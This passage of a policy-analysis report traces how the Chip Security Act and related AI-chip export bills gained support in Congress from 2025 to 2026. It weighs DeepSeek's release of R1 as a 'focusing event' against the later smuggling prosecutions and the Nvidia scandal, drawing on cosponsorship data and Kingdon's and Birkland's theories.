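The scandal also drew attention to government-approved sales. According to records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Commerce Department had allowed American companies to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 of their less advanced chips, including the H200. That is nearly 18 times the 50,000 Hopper chips that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek could use. The Pentagon has linked some of the buyers to the Chinese military. The Chip Security Act would not affect these sales, and the AI Overwatch Act's ban starts with the next generation of chips.

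### The hearing of 3 December

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Jensen Huang and Lutnick on the day Huang resigned. The Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify* reports that he asked both to appear on 3 December and threatened subpoenas if they refused. Members of the House Foreign Affairs and China committees interviewed Huang in private on 1 December.

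At the public hearing two days later, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's chips abroad, according to AFP's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling to China around 2025. In May 2025, he had said there was "no evidence" of diversion. He may have learned of it later that year, but opponents of location checks could no longer rely on that statement.

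Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known Megaspeed was diverting chips and could not answer for companies that bought chips from his customers. McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called Huang's answers "evasive and noncommittal". They strengthened the case for the Chip Security Act, because the senators could have got the number from the government if it had kept the bill's optional record of exported chips. Huizenga's amendment would let the Secretary demand information for the record from anyone involved in making, selling or guarding the chips, not only licence holders.

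Scott endorsed the chip measures the same day, "for the first time" according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee oversees export controls, and leaders normally seek the responsible chair's agreement before adding such a measure to the defence bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

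The timing strongly suggests that the scandal persuaded Scott, but the scandal does not explain how the bills got so far. The House committee had voted unanimously eight months earlier, and Senate managers were preparing to include the three measures in July, when few people outside the industry had heard of Megaspeed. The scandal seems to have removed the last obstacle and made it harder for Nvidia to create new ones. Nvidia had lobbied successfully against the GAIN AI Act in December 2025, but a year later its chief executive was explaining to senators how much he knew about smuggling.

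### Who still mentions DeepSeek?

DeepSeek was still part of the case for the bill in 2026, but the bill's supporters used it differently. The House China committee still tied the bill to its DeepSeek report in the March release carried by Asianet Newsable. FDD Action listed DeepSeek first among its reasons for a yes vote, but cited the alleged Blackwells and did not mention V3 or R1. Mast, Huizenga and Moolenaar did not name DeepSeek in the statements that the Foreign Affairs Committee published that day.

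By late autumn Megaspeed had largely taken DeepSeek's place. The Associated Press reviewed the main smuggling cases and called the allegations against Megaspeed the best known, but did not include DeepSeek. In *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China*, Chan (2026) quotes Shaoyu Yuan of New York University as saying that Congress's China hawks would now have "a story with a name", though they had wanted tighter controls long before the scandal.

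The bill itself has never depended on DeepSeek. The July 2025 draft added a statement that illegal diversion to China was "a significant and growing issue", without naming any company. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment drops the statement and requires a yearly report on how the Chinese military's Rocket Force uses AI.

### The White House and the final text

The White House has reasons to treat the three measures differently. The Chip Security Act fits its policy, since the AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification and officials gave technical help on the bill. The act would also leave the administration free to decide which chips China may buy. The AI Overwatch Act would limit that freedom by putting the Blackwell ban into law, at a time when Trump was using chip sales in his dealings with Beijing. He was preparing to meet Xi Jinping in China when the scandal broke.

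The administration is also divided on smuggling. The Washington Examiner cited an Axios report that Lutnick had been the only Cabinet member to resist Trump's attempts to crack down on the movement of advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through other countries. If that is right, Lutnick, who would write the rules under the Chip Security Act, may be less keen on enforcement than Trump.

Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested on the day of the hearing that Trump might have to bargain. He has little leverage over the defence bill. When he vetoed an earlier one in December 2020, Congress overrode him within days.

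As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Leaders expected to release the text of the defence bill within days, and both chambers still had to vote on it. McGuire thought Congress would probably pass the three measures by the end of the year. If negotiators keep the timetable in Huizenga's amendment and Trump signs the bill on 31 December, the Commerce Secretary will have to give Congress a report by 29 July 2027 and proposed rules by 27 September. Exporters would not have to comply until the end of 2027, nearly three years after DeepSeek released R1.

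## How far DeepSeek changed sponsorship and agency priorities

In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden, widely noticed event that moves a problem up the political agenda. John Kingdon introduced the term in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government. In his account, problems, proposed remedies and political conditions mostly develop separately, but occasionally they come together for a short time. Advocates who already have a remedy can then get it adopted. A crisis helps by making officials notice the problem.

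Birkland's *After Disaster* studied the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and gave the term "focusing event" a narrower meaning. Under his definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote in *During Disaster*, the event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must cause harm or reveal a danger to a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must learn of it at almost the same time.

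DeepSeek meets most of these conditions. Nvidia's record stock market loss brought R1 to the attention of investors, voters and Congress within days. The harm is harder to identify, because only shareholders lost anything immediately and the danger to the American lead in AI was a matter of interpretation. The case resembles the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which did no visible damage. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes how the nuclear industry presented that accident as proof that its safety systems worked. Warren and Hawley similarly took R1 as proof that the chip controls were too loose, while Nvidia took it as proof that DeepSeek had obeyed them.

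Birkland also warns against giving such events too much credit. They can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but the policies that follow draw on existing ideas. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, and the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. Earlier research he cites found that the nuclear power industry in the United States had lost its political support by 1974, before the accident at Three Mile Island that many people believe ended its growth.

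His account suggests four tests for DeepSeek:

1. Did action follow soon afterwards?
2. Do the bills, letters and rules mention it?
3. Did it bring in people who had not worked on the problem before?
4. Did it change the remedy?

### How quickly action followed

Hawley introduced his bill to cut AI ties with China nine days after DeepSeek released R1, and both letters went out within two weeks of the release. BIS told Nvidia about the H20 restriction 79 days after the release, the House China committee proposed location verification after 86 days, and Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act after 108.

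Almost any response would pass Birkland's test, which looks for effects within two years of an event, in this case until January 2027. That period also includes the H20 reversal, the H200 approval, the Super Micro charges and the Nvidia scandal. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office and ordered a review of export controls, less than three weeks after a new Congress began. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress, so members introduce many at the start of the next one, and some chip bills would probably have appeared in early 2025 without R1.

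The previous Congress had already worked on related measures. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi backed the ENFORCE Act in May 2024. An automatically generated list of earlier bills resembling H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act, includes the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip EQUIP Act, which concerned chipmaking equipment. The list, based on U.S. Congress records, is a loose guide, since it also includes a bill on nuclear fuel. But it contains no earlier version of the Chip Security Act, which supports the view that Congress had not previously considered making location verification a legal requirement.

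Hawley's bill was the quickest response and the one most clearly prompted by DeepSeek, but it did not advance. The Chip Security Act, introduced three months later and with a weaker connection to the company, is close to becoming law.

### Who mentioned DeepSeek

The Chip Security Act does not mention DeepSeek, and LaHood was the only one of its first sponsors who made the company a large part of his public case for it.

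Warren's statements show that the argument shifted from DeepSeek to chip smuggling in general. In February 2025 she and Hawley called DeepSeek an export control failure "beyond dispute". When she joined Cotton's bill a year later, she called it "a commonsense fix to the long-standing challenges of chip smuggling", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Joins Cotton on Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced AI Chips*.

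DeepSeek returned to the debate after Reuters reported on its alleged Blackwell chips in February 2026, but it is only the fifth of seven pieces of evidence in Cotton and Huizenga's letter of 20 March. The fourth concerns Megaspeed, which had imported over $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, according to the letter. The sponsors were therefore using the Megaspeed case eight months before the scandal made the company famous.

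Opponents also linked the bill to DeepSeek. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that the bill followed reports that DeepSeek had developed R1 with chips allegedly obtained in violation of US controls. The bill did follow those reports, but the allegation does not match DeepSeek's own figures for R1.

A mention of DeepSeek does not prove that it changed anyone's mind. In their January 2025 letter, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi used DeepSeek to support a position they already held, writing that its use of the H800 "demonstrates what the Select Committee has long argued" (House Select Committee on the CCP). A member might also sign a bill because of DeepSeek and never say so.

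### Who signed the Chip Security Act, and when

According to U.S. Congress records, the Senate bill had no cosponsors when Cotton introduced it and 21 by late June 2026, 12 Republicans and nine Democrats. The House bill began with seven cosponsors besides Huizenga and had 36 by May 2026, 22 Republicans and 14 Democrats. The table groups the cosponsors by which events came before they signed on.

| Period | Main events at or near the start | House cosponsors added | Senate cosponsors added |
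|---|---|---|---|
| Day of introduction, May 2025 | DeepSeek report and H20 restriction in April | 7 | 0 |
| From then to 13 July 2025 | None of those compared here | 2 | 3 |
| 14 July to 7 December 2025 | H20 reversal; White House AI Action Plan | 21 | 4 |
| 8 December 2025 to 19 March 2026 | H200 approval; first reports of DeepSeek's Blackwells | 4 | 3 |
| 20 March to 23 June 2026 | Super Micro charges; House committee vote | 2 | 11 |
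| Total | | 36 | 21 |

Only 12 of the 57 cosponsors signed on before the H20 reversal on 14 July 2025. In the House, unlike in the Senate, most of the growth came in the four months after the reversal. The reversal did not necessarily cause that growth, because the White House endorsed work on location verification only nine days later. The endorsement made the bill safer for Republicans to support, and they accounted for 12 of the 19 members who joined between the endorsement and early November.

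More than half of the bill's Senate cosponsors signed after the Super Micro charges, and the pace rose from about one a month to about one every nine days. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved the bill unanimously within a week of Cotton and Huizenga's letter about the charges, and no new senator signed until 13 April, after both events. Senators may have been responding to the prosecution, to the bill's improved chances, or to requests from its sponsors as work on the defence bill approached.

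Cosponsorship dates are an imprecise guide to when members decided to support a bill. Five House members from both parties became cosponsors on 22 August 2025, which suggests that the sponsors collected names and submitted them together, so a member could have agreed weeks earlier.

Two cosponsorships fit a DeepSeek explanation better than the rest. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky signed on 25 February 2026 and Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota on 26 February, both within three days of the Reuters report on Blackwell chips. The timing could easily be a coincidence, and neither U.S. Congress record gives a reason. If DeepSeek did influence them, it was through the later smuggling allegation, not V3 or R1.

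### Old advocates and new supporters

Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi, Gottheimer and LaHood, who had all acted on DeepSeek early, sponsored the House bill from its first day. The senators who reacted most strongly to DeepSeek were much slower. Hawley did not sign on until 17 December 2025, more than ten months after his letter with Warren and nine days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Warren signed on eight weeks after Hawley. Of the five Republican senators who discussed DeepSeek with Lutnick at his confirmation hearing, only Schmitt had signed on by late June 2026, and he did so on 18 June. These senators would probably have been among the first to join if alarm about DeepSeek had led directly to support for location checks.

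The first three senators to join the bill were Maggie Hassan, Cynthia Lummis and Brian Schatz, all within six weeks of its introduction. None of them had signed Warren and Hawley's letter or discussed DeepSeek in the exchanges with Lutnick. They are more likely to be new supporters, but they may already have favoured chip controls for other reasons.

At least seven of the 59 sponsors, a total that includes Cotton and Huizenga, had publicly addressed DeepSeek in January or February 2025. Others may have done so less visibly. Cotton is not among the seven, but Reuters' *Andy Kim Co-Sponsors Bill Blocking Loosening of Chip Sales to China* (2025) calls him a prominent China hawk, so a member with no known record on DeepSeek was not necessarily new to the subject.

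Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, joined the bill within a week of each other in the autumn of 2025. A month later, days before the H200 announcement, they introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act, which would stop the administration from loosening limits on chip sales to China for 30 months. This suggests they were worried about chips the government might approve as well as chips that smugglers might take.

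Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) reported on 6 November that Cotton had asked Lutnick to work with Malaysia against smugglers. Cotton suggested faster customs clearance for chips with features that help prevent diversion. BIS could have offered exporters this reward without a new law.

### Did the scandal bring in new people?

The available cosponsor lists end before the Nvidia scandal of November 2026. By then the bill was moving through Congress with the defence bill, so a member could support it without cosponsoring it. Press reports are the main evidence for this period.

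The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) reported on 10 November that lawmakers and advocates thought the allegations made chip legislation more likely. AsiaOne's *US lawmakers push China chip rules after Nvidia CEO allegations* (2026) described "renewed calls" for restrictions, which implies that many of the callers had sought them before. Two weeks later, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* suggested that tighter controls might attract a veto-proof majority. As examples of Republican support, it quoted Cramer, who had been a cosponsor of the bill for nine months, and Cotton, who had written it.

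A veto-proof majority would still require 67 votes if every senator voted, and only 22 senators had signed on to the bill by late June. Members who had not signed on might now find it hard to vote against it.

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, is the clearest new supporter. Cotton's bill went to his committee in May 2025, and he first signalled support for it almost 19 months later, on the day he questioned Jensen Huang. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces Scott's opening statement, in which he cited smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access to chips but did not name DeepSeek.

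Scott's role also illustrates a weakness in Kingdon's theory, because a bill could collect cosponsors for a year and still depend on one chairman. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) says the theory has been weak at explaining why policy often stays the same despite many pressures on the agenda. It describes an alternative based on "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who can decide it.

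### What happened to the remedy

The idea of location verification predated R1, but the first letters about DeepSeek called for other measures. The House China committee adopted the idea between early February and mid-April 2025, and no public account explains why. If DeepSeek changed the proposed remedy, it probably did so in those ten weeks, by giving the committee a reason to write a report and look for recommendations to include.

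This part of the story fits well with Birkland's theory that an event prompts a rush of ideas, most of which disappear as people discover their drawbacks. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games and bad parenting, among other things. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which were within its power and provoked less opposition. After R1's release, members proposed measures ranging from bans on an app to a complete break with Chinese AI. The measure now closest to passing no longer requires location checks, and DeepSeek played no known part in that change.

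### What Commerce promised and what it did

In January 2025 Lutnick promised strong enforcement and wanted to use tariffs to make China accept the chip controls. By July the administration was treating the controls as something to trade.

Enforcement became a higher priority, and BIS received a larger budget. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that by late November 2026 Commerce had restricted seven Asian firms, but also that the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies.

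When Trump approved H200 sales to China, Senator Ron Wyden's office said he and his colleagues objected because the administration had disregarded its own Justice Department's warnings about advanced chips reaching the country.

The administration made less progress on location checks. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, has confirmed that the administration is exploring them, according to the CAIS Action Fund. As far as is known, BIS still does not require them.

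The department did not mention DeepSeek in its published reasons for the H20 restriction, the H200 rule or the remote access rule. This is only weak evidence that the company had no influence, because officials usually justify export controls on legal and security grounds and may not name the event that prompted them. Anonymous officials discussed DeepSeek with Reuters in June 2025 and February 2026, so the government was following the company.

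Lawmakers were dissatisfied with the results. Mollenkamp reported that they wanted closer oversight of how Commerce handled export policy (*Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026). In December the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on the 17th, according to Mollman and Feldman (*Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

### The decisions compared

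In this table, "old" describes people who had already favoured tighter controls or had publicly addressed DeepSeek by February 2025. "New" means new to this particular bill or remedy.

| Decision | DeepSeek cited? | New supporters or old? | Remedy | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of January and February 2025 | Yes, as the main example | Mostly old | H20 limits, stricter licensing, customer checks | H20 limits imposed, then relaxed; licences for Singapore in November 2026 |
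| H20 restriction, April 2025 | Not by officials | Not applicable | Licence requirement | Commerce agreed to approve sales in July 2025 |
| House China committee report, April 2025 | Yes, as its subject | Old | Location verification for some licences | Chip Security Act extended the idea to all countries |
| Chip Security Act introduced, May 2025 | Not in the bill; briefly in the joint House release | Mixed: four of eight House sponsors had acted on DeepSeek | Location verification | Approved by a House committee in weaker form |
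| H200 approval, December 2025 | By opponents, not in the official reasons | Not applicable | Sales under conditions | In force since January 2026 |
| Senate sign-ups after the Super Micro charges | One of seven items in the sponsors' letter | Mostly new to the bill | Audits, attestations or location checks | Backing for the bill grew to 22 senators |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | No | Not applicable | Licences for some data centres and five countries | In force |
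| Scott's endorsement, December 2026 | Not in his opening statement | New | Three chip bills | Leaders had agreed to add them to the defence bill |

### Three explanations

No published study appears to have separated DeepSeek's effect on sponsorship from that of later events. Journalists and advocates have mostly described the order of events. Three explanations remain, and each could be true of a different stage.

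DeepSeek may have caused the shift. The House China committee first recommended location verification in a report about DeepSeek, and neither Foster nor Cotton is known to have proposed tracking chips before R1. But the senators most alarmed by DeepSeek did not support the bill until much later, and most of its early sponsors gave other reasons. If DeepSeek influenced any decision at Commerce, it was probably the H20 restriction, because DeepSeek's models had increased Chinese demand for the chip. But that restriction lasted only three months.

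DeepSeek may instead have given existing advocates a better example. This fits the early evidence better. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi said DeepSeek confirmed their long-held view, Warren and Hawley added older complaints about Chinese chipmakers to their letter, and researchers had designed the location check in 2024. The explanation fits Foster less well, because his proposal had no known history before 2025. It also cannot explain why support grew so much after the first few months.

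Later events probably built most of that support. Nearly four-fifths of the cosponsors signed after the H20 reversal, and Scott waited for the Nvidia scandal. DeLeo and colleagues cite research that openings for new policy tend to come from repeated experience of a problem rather than from single events. By 2026, members could point to several prosecutions as well as allegations. But these events helped a bill that already existed, and without it the scandal might have led only to hearings or a much less developed proposal.

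DeepSeek most likely caused a location verification bill to be introduced earlier, perhaps by several months, though that figure is a guess. Later events gave the bill enough support to reach the defence bill. Even without DeepSeek, someone would probably have proposed a similar bill during this Congress, because chip smuggling was already a known problem in 2024 and the remedy had been set out in writing.

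### What evidence would settle it

Drafts and emails would be the most useful evidence. If Foster's notes or early drafts of his proposal date from 2024, DeepSeek did not give him the idea. If they begin in February 2025 and discuss R1, the case for a direct effect is much stronger. The House China committee's drafts from February to April could show whether DeepSeek prompted its recommendation. Internal BIS memos could show whether DeepSeek's effect on demand for H20s led to the April restriction.

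Another approach would be to count how often members discussed chip smuggling each month from 2022 onwards. DeLeo and colleagues similarly used mentions of infectious diseases in the Congressional Record and the New York Times over 25 years to compare the effect of COVID-19 with those of Ebola and influenza. If discussion of chip smuggling was already rising in 2024 and rose only briefly after R1, DeepSeek was probably just a convenient example. A sudden and lasting increase in early 2025 would suggest that it had a larger effect.

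The same method would be difficult to apply to chips because the events are few and close together. The Information reported on DeepSeek's alleged Blackwells in the same month that Trump approved H200 sales, so counting monthly mentions could not separate their effects. We also can't observe what Congress would have done if DeepSeek had never released R1. The Chip Security Act is an unusual case because it attracts attention mainly for how far it got. A fair comparison would include bills that DeepSeek inspired but Congress ignored.
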